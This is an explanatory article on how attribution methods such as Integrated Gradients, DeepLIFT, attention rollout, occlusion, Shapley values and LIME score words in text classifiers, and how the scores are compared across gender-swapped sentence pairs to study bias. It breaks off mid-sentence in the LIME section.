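# Attribution scores for text classifiers and their comparison across gender-swapped inputs

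## Text classifiers, word scores and gender-swapped sentences

An attribution score expresses how much a word contributed to the output of a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes such as "positive" and "negative" or "toxic" and "non-toxic". Researchers in explainable AI, the study of how to make the decisions of neural networks understandable to people, have developed many methods for computing these scores. Researchers can use the scores to look for gender bias. They copy a sentence, change only its gendered words, and compare the attribution scores for the two versions.

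Gupta, Vijay and Ramesh illustrate the idea in *Beyond the Binary* with "He was furious", "She was furious" and "They were furious". A sentiment classifier should classify all three the same way. If it does not, the attribution scores might show which word is responsible, and a developer could then try to correct the model. This depends on the scores' faithfulness, the degree to which they reflect what drives the model's output, and researchers disagree about how faithful they are.

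### From words to a probability

Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers that output a probability. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, work through the case of a short film review. They describe the review by six features, among them the number of positive words (3) and the number of negative words (2). Each feature has a weight, 2.5 for positive words and −5.0 for negative ones. The classifier multiplies every feature by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. The sum is the logit, the raw score for the class, and for this review it comes to 0.833. The sigmoid function then turns the logit z into a probability:

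p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is 0.70, so the classifier labels the review positive. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, the usual boundary between the two labels. The sigmoid is steep near 0 and flattens towards both ends, so a one-point change in the logit has a large effect when the probability is near 0.5 but very little when the probability is close to 0 or 1.

Classifiers built on neural language models also end by converting logits into probabilities, but they compute the logits in more steps. The chapter on masked language models by Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describes these steps for BERT, a widely used model with about 100 million parameters. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. The model looks up an embedding for each token, a list of 768 numbers, and adds a second list that encodes the token's position.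 Each of the model's twelve layers then updates every token's embedding with information from all the other tokens, to the left and to the right, so the final embedding of "she" is different beside "furious" than beside "happy". A special marker precedes every text, and its final embedding represents the whole text. A last set of weights, the classifier head, converts that embedding into one logit per class. The softmax function, which does for several classes what the sigmoid does for two, then converts the logits into probabilities.

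BERT acquires most of its knowledge of language before it is trained on labelled reviews. In this earlier stage, it learns to predict missing tokens, most of which have been replaced by a special mask token. Developers then fine-tune it by training the head, and often some of the layers below, on labelled texts. The mask token remains in the vocabulary, and several attribution methods use it in place of an absent word.

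A general-purpose language model can classify text without a separate classification head. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested both fine-tuned BERT models and general-purpose language models from the Llama and Qwen families. They prompted the general-purpose models with a definition of hate speech, a comment and a question about whether the comment fits the definition. Both kinds of model yield a probability for each class. The meaning of that probability depends on the training labels. For example, the Perspective API, a toxicity classifier examined in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), estimates how likely a reader is to perceive a comment as toxic.

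In the film review, we can see directly that the positive words added 7.5 to the logit and the negative words subtracted 10. A BERT classifier's logit can't be split into a product for each word in this way, because twelve layers mix the words together first. As a substitute, an attribution method takes a text of n tokens and a class c and returns n numbers, one for each token's contribution to the prediction of c. Wang and colleagues write these as a₁ᶜ to aₙᶜ. In methods that give signed scores, a positive number means that the token pushed the output towards the class, and a negative number means that it pushed the output away. How much a token contributed to the output for a given text has no single answer until someone chooses what to compare the text with, such as the same text without the word or a text in which every word is blank.

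### How researchers make a gender-swapped pair

A gender-swapped pair is a text and a copy that replaces only the gendered words with their counterparts. As in a controlled experiment, if two inputs differ in only one respect, any difference in the output must come from it. *Bias Beyond English* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily a swap can introduce a second difference. Replacing "boy" with "girl" changes only the gender, whereas "woman" would also change the age, "lady" the register and "sister" the relationship.

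The best-known collection of such sentences is the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) describe in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*. They wrote eleven templates with a slot for a person. Seven of these also have a slot for an emotion word, as in "The conversation with <person> was <emotional situation word>", and the other four are neutral, such as "I saw <person> in the market". The person slot takes sixty expressions, made up of ten pairs of noun phrases (such as "my sister" and "my brother") and forty first names, half female and half male. With twenty emotion words for each of the seven emotional templates, the corpus has 8,640 sentences. Because the first names, unlike the noun phrases, have no natural partners, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compare the average score over all the female names with the average over all the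 male ones.

Templates give clean pairs but short, artificial sentences. To swap the gender of ordinary text, researchers use a list of word pairs that works in both directions. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) introduced the technique to produce balanced training data, with pairs such as "he" and "she", "actor" and "actress", "queen" and "king". The word "her" is ambiguous, because it corresponds to "him" in "I saw her" and to "his" in "her teacher". According to *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019), the 2018 work handled this by labelling each word's part of speech, so that "her teacher was proud of her" correctly became "his teacher was proud of him". The 2018 work also left a gendered word unchanged when it referred to someone with a proper name, so that Queen Elizabeth would not become a king. Hall Maudslay and colleagues objected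 that this rule leaves every "he" that refers to a named man, such as Tom, in place, together with whatever the text associates with him. They swapped the names as well, pairing 2,500 male with 2,500 female first names so that the two names in each pair were about equally common and equally specific to one gender.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule-based swap that had to be fast enough to run on every response a language model produced during training. The program replaces all the terms in a single pass, so "men and women" becomes "women and men". Two successive passes, one from male to female and one back, would first produce "women and women" and then "men and men". The program replaces "her" with "him" after verbs such as "gave" or before words such as "tomorrow", and with "his" everywhere else. "I gave her the report,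 and her manager approved it" therefore becomes "I gave him the report, and his manager approved it". Applying the swap twice restores the original text. The program leaves quotations, computer code, web and email addresses and certain fixed phrases unchanged.

Demir and colleagues also list the limits of their rules. The program does not change names or implicit cues to gender, and it can choose the wrong pronoun in rare constructions. It also swaps every gendered term, whoever the term refers to. For example, "His advice to his son" becomes "Her advice to her daughter", which changes the gender of two people, so a difference in a classifier's output could come from either change. A language model could handle such cases, but they decided against using one because of the cost and because it might introduce other demographic changes. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual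 Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, instead trained a model to write the swapped text, because word lists can produce ungrammatical sentences and leave words outside the list unchanged.

Grammar makes gender swaps harder outside English. In Spanish and Hebrew, adjectives and verbs also carry gender endings, so changing one noun forces changes elsewhere in the sentence (*Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, 2019). The paired sentences can therefore differ in more than one word. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues worked with native speakers to rewrite the English templates for Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German, and built gender agreement into the Spanish and German versions.

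### The score gap

The simplest way to compare a gender-swapped pair is to run the classifier on both texts and compute the score gap, which is the output for the original minus the output for the swapped copy, for the same class. The gap can be measured in logits or in probabilities, and the two can differ considerably because the sigmoid is flat at both ends. Researchers generally prefer the size of the gap to a count of changed labels because the cut-off for "toxic" varies between applications. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* adds that a large change in score is informative even when it doesn't cross the cut-off.

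To summarise a whole corpus, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues take the average over N pairs:

average gap = (1/N) · Σ [ R(male version) − R(female version) ]

R is the sentiment score, from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), so the average can range from −4 to 4. The order of subtraction is fixed because the sign would otherwise depend on which version was the original. A positive average means the system rates sentences about men more favourably. With a toxicity score, it would mean the opposite. Kiritchenko and Mohammad subtract in the opposite order, taking the male score from the female score, so comparing figures across studies requires checking both the type of score and the order of subtraction.

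Kiritchenko and Mohammad applied their corpus to 219 submissions from a 2018 competition in which systems rated the intensity of an emotion, or of positive sentiment, from 0 to 1. Each submission yielded 1,584 comparisons between female and male versions of a sentence. Roughly three quarters of the submissions on the emotion tasks, and 86 per cent of those on the sentiment task, consistently gave higher scores to one gender. In these submissions the average difference was small, at most 0.03, although the largest single difference was 0.34.

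An average can hide a classifier's sensitivity to gendered words when the differences go in both directions. Twelve of the submissions that rated anger showed no statistically significant difference between the genders. In these twelve, the female version scored higher in some pairs and lower in others, by about 0.04 on average in each case, which is roughly twice the movement in the submissions that consistently scored the female version higher. Averages also hide how a bias is distributed. On the five-point scale, the average difference is 0.12 whether three pairs in a hundred differ by the full four points or twelve differ by one point.

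Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative gaps from cancelling. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) average |f(x) − f(x′)|, where f is the predicted probability of toxicity, x the original and x′ the swapped copy. Wang and colleagues use a similar measure for the model's predicted class. On a collection of online comments, they found an average absolute gap for gender of 0.66 percentage points in their standard BERT classifier and 2.41 in a prompted Qwen model. The gaps for race were 3.17 and 2.55, respectively. Errors in the attribution scores could easily hide gender effects this small. A gap near zero does not show that a model is unbiased, because, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues note, a test of this kind finds only the biases it tests for.

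### What a gap leaves open

The score gap between a sentence and its gender-swapped version shows whether the classifier's output changes, and computing it requires no attribution method. Researchers use attribution scores to study which words contribute to the change. Neither measurement establishes whether the change is unfair.

Garg and colleagues' toxicity model rated "Some people are gay" 98 per cent likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2 per cent, a gap that most people would call unfair. They contrast this with "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", which a good classifier should score differently because only the first is a common insult. Forcing equal scores could harm the group that the insult targets. They expected such asymmetric pairs to be rarer among comments that human raters had judged harmless, so they analysed those comments separately.

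Demir and colleagues faced the same problem with language models' answers, and sorted 2,582 prompt pairs that differ only in gender or race. They labelled 1,737 pairs invariant, meaning that both versions should get the same answer, as with a request for cooking instructions. Another 379 were dependent, meaning that the answers should differ, as with a request for notable female or male filmmakers. For the remaining 466, either approach was acceptable. A language model assigned the labels under a policy written with domain experts, and Demir and colleagues concede that the labels rest on contestable value judgements. The sentences in the Equity Evaluation Corpus are easier to judge, since it is hard to think of a reason why "furious" should be more negative about a woman than about a man.

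### A toy classifier

A classifier small enough to check by hand makes the remaining difficulty visible. Suppose that its logit for the class "negative" is

2·furious + 0.5·she + 1·she·furious

where each variable is 1 if the word is present and 0 if a mask token has taken its place. The words "he" and "was" add nothing. "She was furious" scores 2 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.5 and "He was furious" scores 2. With the first sentence as the original, the score gap is 1.5. In probabilities the two sentences come to about 0.97 and 0.88, a gap of only 0.09, and the classifier labels both of them negative. A test that counted changed labels would find nothing.

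The last term of the formula counts only when "she" and "furious" are both present, which Jurafsky and Martin call a feature interaction. If a mask token replaced "furious" in both sentences, the gap would shrink to 0.5. The other point of the gap therefore depends on the two words together, and an attribution method that gives each word its own score has to assign that point to one of them or split it between them.

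## Scores computed from gradients and attention

Attribution methods differ in how they divide the point that "she" and "furious" together contribute to the toy logit. Gradient-based methods start from how fast the output changes when the input changes slightly, a rate that neural network training software already calculates. Attention-based methods use weights that the model computes when mixing information between tokens.

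### Plain gradients and input times gradient

Suppose a model's output F depends on the input numbers x₁ to xₙ. The gradient for xᵢ, written ∂F/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which F rises as xᵢ increases and the other numbers stay fixed. In the film review example, the logit's gradient for the number of negative words is its weight, −5.0, whatever the review contains. In a deep network the gradient varies with the input, so the word "she" can have a large gradient in one sentence and a small one in another.

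A plain gradient measures sensitivity, not contribution. Input times gradient turns it into a contribution by multiplying it by the input value:

score of xᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

For the film review, this gives 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 for the positive words and 2 × (−5.0) = −10 for the negative ones, exactly the amounts these words added to the logit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the product a reasonable starting point for deep networks too. But the scores are guaranteed to add up properly only if the model is linear, and the toy classifier isn't.

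To take gradients of the toy classifier, let its two variables vary continuously from 0 (masked) to 1 (present). Write s for "she" and u for "furious":

F(s, u) = 2u + 0.5s + su

The gradient for "she" is 0.5 + u and the gradient for "furious" is 2 + s. In "She was furious" both variables equal 1, so the gradients are 1.5 and 3. Multiplying each gradient by its input value of 1 gives scores of 1.5 for "she" and 3 for "furious". Their sum, 4.5, exceeds the logit of 3.5 because each score includes the full value of the term su.

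Gradients can also make a contribution look too small. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. f rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets a score of 0 even though it raised the output from 0 to 1.

The sigmoid causes the same problem when the output is a probability. "She was furious" has a probability of 0.97, where the sigmoid's slope is only about 0.028, so input times gradient gives "she" 0.04 and "furious" 0.09. These scores sum to 0.13, but the probability is 0.47 higher than the fully masked sentence's 0.5.

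### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, avoids both errors by averaging the gradient along a path. The path starts at a baseline input x′, such as the masked sentence, and runs in a straight line to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The number α is the fraction of the way travelled, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the toy classifier, the baseline is s = 0 and u = 0, so both variables equal α at every point on the path. The calculation for each word is then short:

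she: ∫₀¹ (0.5 + α) dα = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0

furious: ∫₀¹ (2 + α) dα = 2 + 0.5 = 2.5

These scores add up to 3.5. Each word's score is the amount it contributes alone (0.5 and 2) plus half of the interaction.

The match with the logit is an instance of completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

For any model with suitable gradients, the Integrated Gradients scores add up to the total change in output. As α increases, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all inputs, of each gradient times (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Integrating this rate over the whole path gives the total change, and each input's score is its contribution to that total. The toy classifier's logit is 0 for the masked sentence, so the total equals the logit for the original sentence.

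For a real network nobody can solve the integral by hand. Programs approximate it with a Riemann sum, which takes the gradient at m evenly spaced points and averages:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

With m = 1, the only point is the input itself, and the toy scores are again 1.5 and 3. With m = 10 they are 1.05 and 2.55, and with m = 50 they are 1.01 and 2.51. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the correct value. They advise developers to check the sum and add steps if it is too far from that value.

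According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of the scores a meaning. A score of 1.0 for "she" represents one point of the logit. But completeness fixes only the total, so scores of 3.5 and 0 would also satisfy it.

The path determines the split. If it introduced "she" before "furious", "she" would get 0.5 and "furious" would get 3. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by proving that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with identical roles in the function and equal values.

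Changing the baseline also changes the split, and usually the total. Sarpong and Commey (2026) demonstrate this in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, with the function x₁x₂, which has the same kind of interaction as the toy classifier. If the baseline in the toy example keeps "she" and masks only "furious", "she" scores 0 and "furious" scores 3. The model and the sentence are the same as before, but the scores now explain the difference between "She was furious" and "She was [masked]". Both contain "she", so comparing them cannot reveal an effect of "she" on its own.

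Attribution scores also depend on whether they are computed from logits or probabilities. Integrated Gradients, applied to the toy probability, would distribute the 0.47 difference between 0.5 and 0.97 across the input features. A researcher who wants to relate attribution scores to a score gap therefore has to compute both on the same scale.

### DeepLIFT and relevance propagation

DeepLIFT needs only about one gradient calculation for each text, while Integrated Gradients needs dozens or hundreds. It runs the network on the text and on a baseline input, records how much every neuron's activation differs between the two, and works backwards from the output. At each step it replaces the gradient with a multiplier, the change in a neuron's output divided by the change in its input. In the example with the flat section, x rises from 0 to 2 and the output rises by 1, so the multiplier is 0.5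 and x receives the correct contribution of 1. DeepLIFT's scores also satisfy completeness.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and passes it back through the network as "relevance". Each neuron distributes its relevance among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. In its basic form the rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is neuron i's contribution to neuron j, the activation times the connecting weight. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the token scores add up to the output F(x), without subtraction of a baseline output. The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two neurons contribute 3 and −2.9 to a neuron with a relevance of 1, they receive 30 and −29. A common variant adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent this.

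Both methods can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed such a pair:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, f and g both output 1. Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both functions. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f, but 2 and −1 for g. Sarpong and Commey list this rule as independent of the implementation, which the example contradicts. In a study of gender bias, DeepLIFT could assign different scores to "she" in two classifiers that have identical score gaps on every pair of sentences.

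How much these methods differ depends on the network. According to Sarpong and Commey, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule approaches Integrated Gradients for small changes to the input, but only in networks without attention layers or connections that skip layers, and BERT has both. They also describe a version of relevance propagation for models like BERT, which passes relevance through the attention layers and the rest of the network.

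### From an embedding to one score per token

The toy classifier has one number per word, whereas BERT represents each token with an embedding of 768 numbers, and a gradient method scores each number. To get one score per token, researchers generally take the sum, the mean or the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squares) of the 768 scores.

The sum keeps the sign and preserves completeness. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) adds the scores this way and then divides each result by the overall size of the sentence's scores, so the final scores no longer add up to a difference in logits. The mean also keeps the sign and gives the same ranking as the sum, but every score is 768 times smaller.

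The L2 norm is never negative, so it discards the direction of the contribution. It can also change the ranking. Three imaginary tokens with two-number embeddings are enough to see this:

| Scores within the embedding | Sum | Mean | L2 norm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| −0.3 and −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 and −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.78 |

The token in the last row has the largest norm but almost no net effect, because its two scores nearly cancel. The other two tokens have opposite effects and the same norm. If they were "she" and "he" in a gender-swapped pair, comparing norms would show no difference, even though the sums would differ by 1.2.

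A tokeniser may split one word into several tokens, so a score for the whole word requires combining the token scores. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) added the scores of the three tokens that made up "unmotivated". If the token scores are themselves sums, adding them preserves the total.

### Attention weights, rollout and flow

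Attention weights need no such reduction, because each weight already corresponds to a pair of tokens. In every layer, BERT updates each token's embedding using a weighted average of vectors derived from all the tokens. The weights in each average are positive and add up to 1. BERT classifies a text from the final embedding of the special marker at the start of the text, so the simplest attention score for a word is its weight in the average used to update that marker's embedding. Each layer computes several sets of weights in parallel, and the score is averaged over these sets.

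In the last layer, however, the embedding at the position of "she" already contains information from the rest of the sentence. Attention rollout tries to trace the weights back to the original tokens by multiplying the layers' attention matrices. The formula in Sarpong and Commey's survey is

Ã = ∏ (A⁽ˡ⁾ + I)/2, for l = 1 to L

A⁽ˡ⁾ contains the attention weights of layer l. The identity matrix I represents the part of each embedding that the layer copies forward unchanged. Suppose a text consists of the marker and "she", and the model has two layers with the same weights. The marker's attention weights are 0.4 on "she" and 0.6 on itself, and the weight of "she" on itself is 0.8. Averaging with the identity matrix changes these to 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. Information from "she" can reach the marker in the second layer (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18) or in the first (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16), so the rollout score is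 0.34.

Attention flow uses the same weights but treats them as the capacities of pipes. A word's score is the largest amount that could flow from its position at the bottom of the network to the marker's final embedding. Rollout multiplies the weights along each route and adds up the products, whereas flow limits each route to the capacity of its narrowest pipe.

An attention weight doesn't indicate whether a token raises or lowers a logit. It determines how much of the token's vector enters an average, and later layers determine that vector's effect on the logit. For example, a sentiment classifier could give "delighted" a large weight even though the word lowers the logit for the negative class. The weight is also the same for every class, so it doesn't indicate whether a token supports "toxic" or "non-toxic".

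Attention weights add up to 1 in both versions of a gender-swapped pair, and so do rollout scores. If "she" gets 0.1 more than "he", the other tokens must together get 0.1 less. The attribution differences therefore always add up to zero, so their sum can't be used to measure the score gap.

Attention weights also leave out part of the computation. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection for an older type of network in which information reached the output through a memory as well as through attention. In BERT, each layer transforms every embedding separately after the attention step. Sarpong and Commey cite experiments in which quite different attention weights produced nearly the same predictions, but also the view that attention can be one plausible explanation among several. Attention weights may help show where information could have come from, but they are not enough to measure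 how far "she" raised a logit.

### Choosing a baseline input for a text

The usual baseline for an image is a black picture, but text has no obvious equivalent. Researchers have tried at least four substitutes for each word's embedding: a vector of zeros, the padding token's embedding, the mask token's embedding, and the mean of all embeddings in the vocabulary. Like Aghababaei and colleagues, they generally leave the special markers at the start and end of the text unchanged so that these markers score zero.

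With a vector of zeros as the baseline, the scores measure how the classifier's output changes as each embedding grows from zero to full length. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) points out, in describing a related technique, that multiplying an embedding by 0.25 changes its length but not its direction. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended the zero baseline, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, which makes zero the limiting case of an unimportant word. They acknowledged that it doesn't correspond to any valid text.

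Padding tokens bring short texts up to the same length as longer ones so that a program can process them together. When padding is the baseline, the scores compare the words with this filler. The comparison isn't fully neutral, because the model is normally set to ignore padding and may have learned nothing useful about it. Enguehard argues that an untrained padding embedding could by chance lie close to some words and far from others.

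With mask tokens as the baseline, the scores compare the sentence with one whose words are all unknown. Enguehard prefers this baseline because training has taught the model to treat the mask token as a stand-in for any word. But BERT was trained on texts with only some of their tokens masked, so a fully masked sentence is unlike its training data. This is less of a problem for the model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), which was trained to reconstruct texts with anything from none to all of their tokens masked. Many language models that generate text from left to right have no mask token, so researchers have to use zeros or padding instead.

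The mean embedding compares each word with an average over the whole vocabulary, including tokens as different as "she", "he" and "furious". This average may not resemble any actual token.

A good baseline should also have an output close to zero, so that the scores explain the output for the text and not just its distance from some arbitrary value. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, measured this for inputs made only of mask or padding tokens:

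| Input made only of | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

They recommend the mask token for this reason. But the sentences in template collections such as the Equity Evaluation Corpus are short, often under ten words, and at that length the mask baseline is not neutral either. Completeness still holds, but the baseline's part of the model's output is not included in any word's score. Both sentences of a pair can share a fully masked baseline, which is a practical advantage.

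Aghababaei and colleagues compared all four baselines and came to a different conclusion. Their model, based on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, rates how much a text expresses agency, meaning a focus on pursuing goals. They used tweets, personal stories and sentences from film reviews. The baselines performed similarly, but the mask baseline was consistently the worst at picking out the words that mattered to the model. They chose the zero baseline because its output was the most reliable overall. Enguehard, by contrast, found that Integrated Gradients improved greatly with mask tokens instead of padding. The disagreement may come partly from the tests. Enguehard replaces important words with masks, which could favour scores that already measure contributions against masks, whereas Aghababaei and colleagues describe removing the words.

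### Points that are no word

With every one of these baselines, the path passes through points that the model never had to process in training. The embeddings of real tokens are separate points in a space with 768 dimensions, and a straight line from the mask token to "furious" passes between them. A point 40 per cent of the way along, for example, is not the embedding of any word. Yet the gradients at such points make up most of the Integrated Gradients score.

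Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, tried to solve this by bending the path so that its intermediate points lie close to real words. Sinha Roy and Kundu found that the bent path could deviate far from the straight line, which made the sum less accurate. For BERT, the median error in completeness was 44 per cent on a set of single sentences and 110 per cent on longer reviews. Their own version marks evenly spaced points on the straight line, then looks for a nearby word at each one, and it reduced the errors to 26 and 15 per cent.

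Enguehard raised a different concern, that ordinary Integrated Gradients blends all the words with the baseline at once, so the intermediate "sentences" may have no clear meaning even if each point is near a word. Sequential Integrated Gradients moves each word in turn from the mask token to its actual embedding, keeping all the other words intact. However, this loses completeness across the sentence. Before the final rescaling, the toy classifier would again get 1.5 for "she" and 3 for "furious", because each calculation assigns the whole interaction to the word that moves.

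### Comparisons on film reviews

Researchers often test these methods on SST-2, which contains sentences from film reviews, and IMDb, which contains full-length reviews. Enguehard measured comprehensiveness, which is how much the prediction fell when the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest scores were masked. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used DiffID, which compares the effect of adding the highest-scoring tokens first with the effect of removing them first. Higher values are better on both measures, but values on one cannot be compared with values on the other.

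| Study and measure | Model | Texts | Input times gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Enguehard, comprehensiveness | BERT | SST-2 | 0.092 | 0.345 |
| Enguehard, comprehensiveness | BERT | IMDb | 0.089 | 0.302 |
| Kim and colleagues, DiffID | BERT-base | SST-2 | 0.238 | 0.268 |
| Kim and colleagues, DiffID | BERT-base | IMDb | 0.215 | 0.228 |
| Kim and colleagues, DiffID | BERT-large | IMDb | 0.195 | 0.162 |

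In Enguehard's tests, masking the tokens chosen by Integrated Gradients lowered BERT's prediction more than three times as much as masking those chosen by input times gradient. DeepLIFT did no better than input times gradient, scoring 0.090 on SST-2 and 0.070 on IMDb. Kim and colleagues found much smaller differences, and input times gradient did better than Integrated Gradients on BERT-large. Integrated Gradients therefore often does better, but not always, and the size of its advantage depends heavily on the test.

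Results for the same method vary between studies, and so does the ranking of methods. Sinha Roy and Kundu report a comprehensiveness of 0.237 for Integrated Gradients with BERT on SST-2 and 0.145 on IMDb, well below Enguehard's figures. Sanyal and Ren's bent-path method scores higher than Integrated Gradients on SST-2 in Sinha Roy and Kundu's tests (0.293 against 0.237) but lower in Enguehard's, which used the mask baseline (0.287 against 0.345). Enguehard concludes that the gaps between words may matter less than Sanyal and Ren supposed.

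A method scores well on all of these tests if it finds the words that express a review's sentiment. It can still misestimate a small contribution from "she", which would rarely be among the top 20 per cent of tokens in a long text.

Different methods may also work better on short texts, which gender-swap studies usually use. Enguehard's sequential variant of Integrated Gradients reached 0.392 on SST-2 with BERT, better than the ordinary version. Aghababaei and colleagues used a zero baseline for both methods and found that the sequential variant improved only comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to about ten tokens. On their shortest texts, the sequential variant took 4.66 seconds per text, compared with 0.45 for Integrated Gradients and 0.05 for DeepLIFT.

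## Scores computed by removing or masking words

Removal-based methods need only a classifier's outputs, not access to its gradients or attention weights. They run the classifier on copies of a text with some words missing and calculate scores from the changes in the output. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 published methods work this way. The methods differ in how they remove a word, which output they measure and how they turn the measurements into one score per word.

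The toy classifier's logit is 0 when mask tokens replace both "she" and "furious", 0.5 when only "she" is visible, 2 when only "furious" is visible and 3.5 when both are. These four numbers are enough to compute every removal-based score for "She was furious".

### Occlusion

Occlusion, also called leave-one-out, removes one word at a time and records how far the output falls. If F(S) is the output when only the words in the set S are visible, and D is the set of all the words in the text, then

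score of i = F(D) − F(D without i)

Masking "she" lowers the toy logit from 3.5 to 2, so "she" scores 1.5. Masking "furious" instead lowers it to 0.5, so "furious" scores 3.0. Input times gradient gave the same scores, and their sum again exceeds the logit because it counts the interaction twice.

Real classifiers can behave similarly. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, fine-tuned BERT to detect misogynous tweets. Their model gave "Ann is in the kitchen" a probability of 0.53 of being misogynous. Erasing "Ann" lowered this by 0.40, and erasing "kitchen" lowered it by 0.24. The two drops add up to more than 0.53, so the words' effects on the probability can't simply add together.

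Occlusion can also miss an effect. Suppose a classifier adds one point to the logit if a text contains any feminine word. In "She hurt herself", masking either "she" or "herself" leaves the other, so the logit doesn't change and both words score 0. Texts about a person often mark gender several times, so a low occlusion score for "she" is weak evidence that a classifier ignores gender.

### Shapley values

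Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For a text, the players are the words and the payoff is the classifier's output. The calculation starts with every word masked, reveals the words one at a time and records how much the output changes as each word appears. A word's Shapley value is the average change in output when it is revealed, taken over all possible orders.

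In the toy sentence, only the relative order of "she" and "furious" matters. If "she" appears first, it adds 0.5 and "furious" then adds 3. If "furious" appears first, it adds 2 and "she" then adds 1.5. The averages are 1.0 for "she" and 2.5 for "furious", the same as the Integrated Gradients scores. In the example with "herself", each feminine word would get 0.5 instead of 0.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the general formula for a text of n words:

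φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out word i. The fraction is the share of orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before i. With three words, for example, word i comes first in a third of the orderings, so the effect of adding it to the fully masked text has a weight of 1/3.

Lundberg and Lee named the resulting scores SHAP values and showed that they are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores satisfy completeness, with the empty text as the baseline input. A missing word scores 0. If a model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, the word's score does not fall. This result determines how to divide the output once a method of removing words has been chosen, but not which method is right.

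### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approximates the classifier with a simple linear formula for texts close to the original. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method. One of its examples was a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers that have nothing to do with either subject.

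Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the steps of the standard program for a text with d distinct words:

1. Draw a random number between 1 and d, and remove that many words, chosen at random.
2. Run the classifier on the remaining text and record the probability of the class.
3. Repeat this many times, by default until there are 5,000 copies.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the fewer words the copy has lost.
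5. Fit a linear formula to the weighted results.

The fit chooses an intercept b₀ and one coefficient bⱼ per word to minimise

Σₖ πₖ · (yₖ − b₀ − Σⱼ bⱼzₖⱼ)²

Here yₖ is the output for copy k, and zₖⱼ is 1 if the copy still contains word j and 0 if it does not. The coefficient bⱼ is the word's attribution score. The program also adds a small penalty for large coefficients, which hardly matters with 5,000 copies. The weight of a copy that has lost s words is

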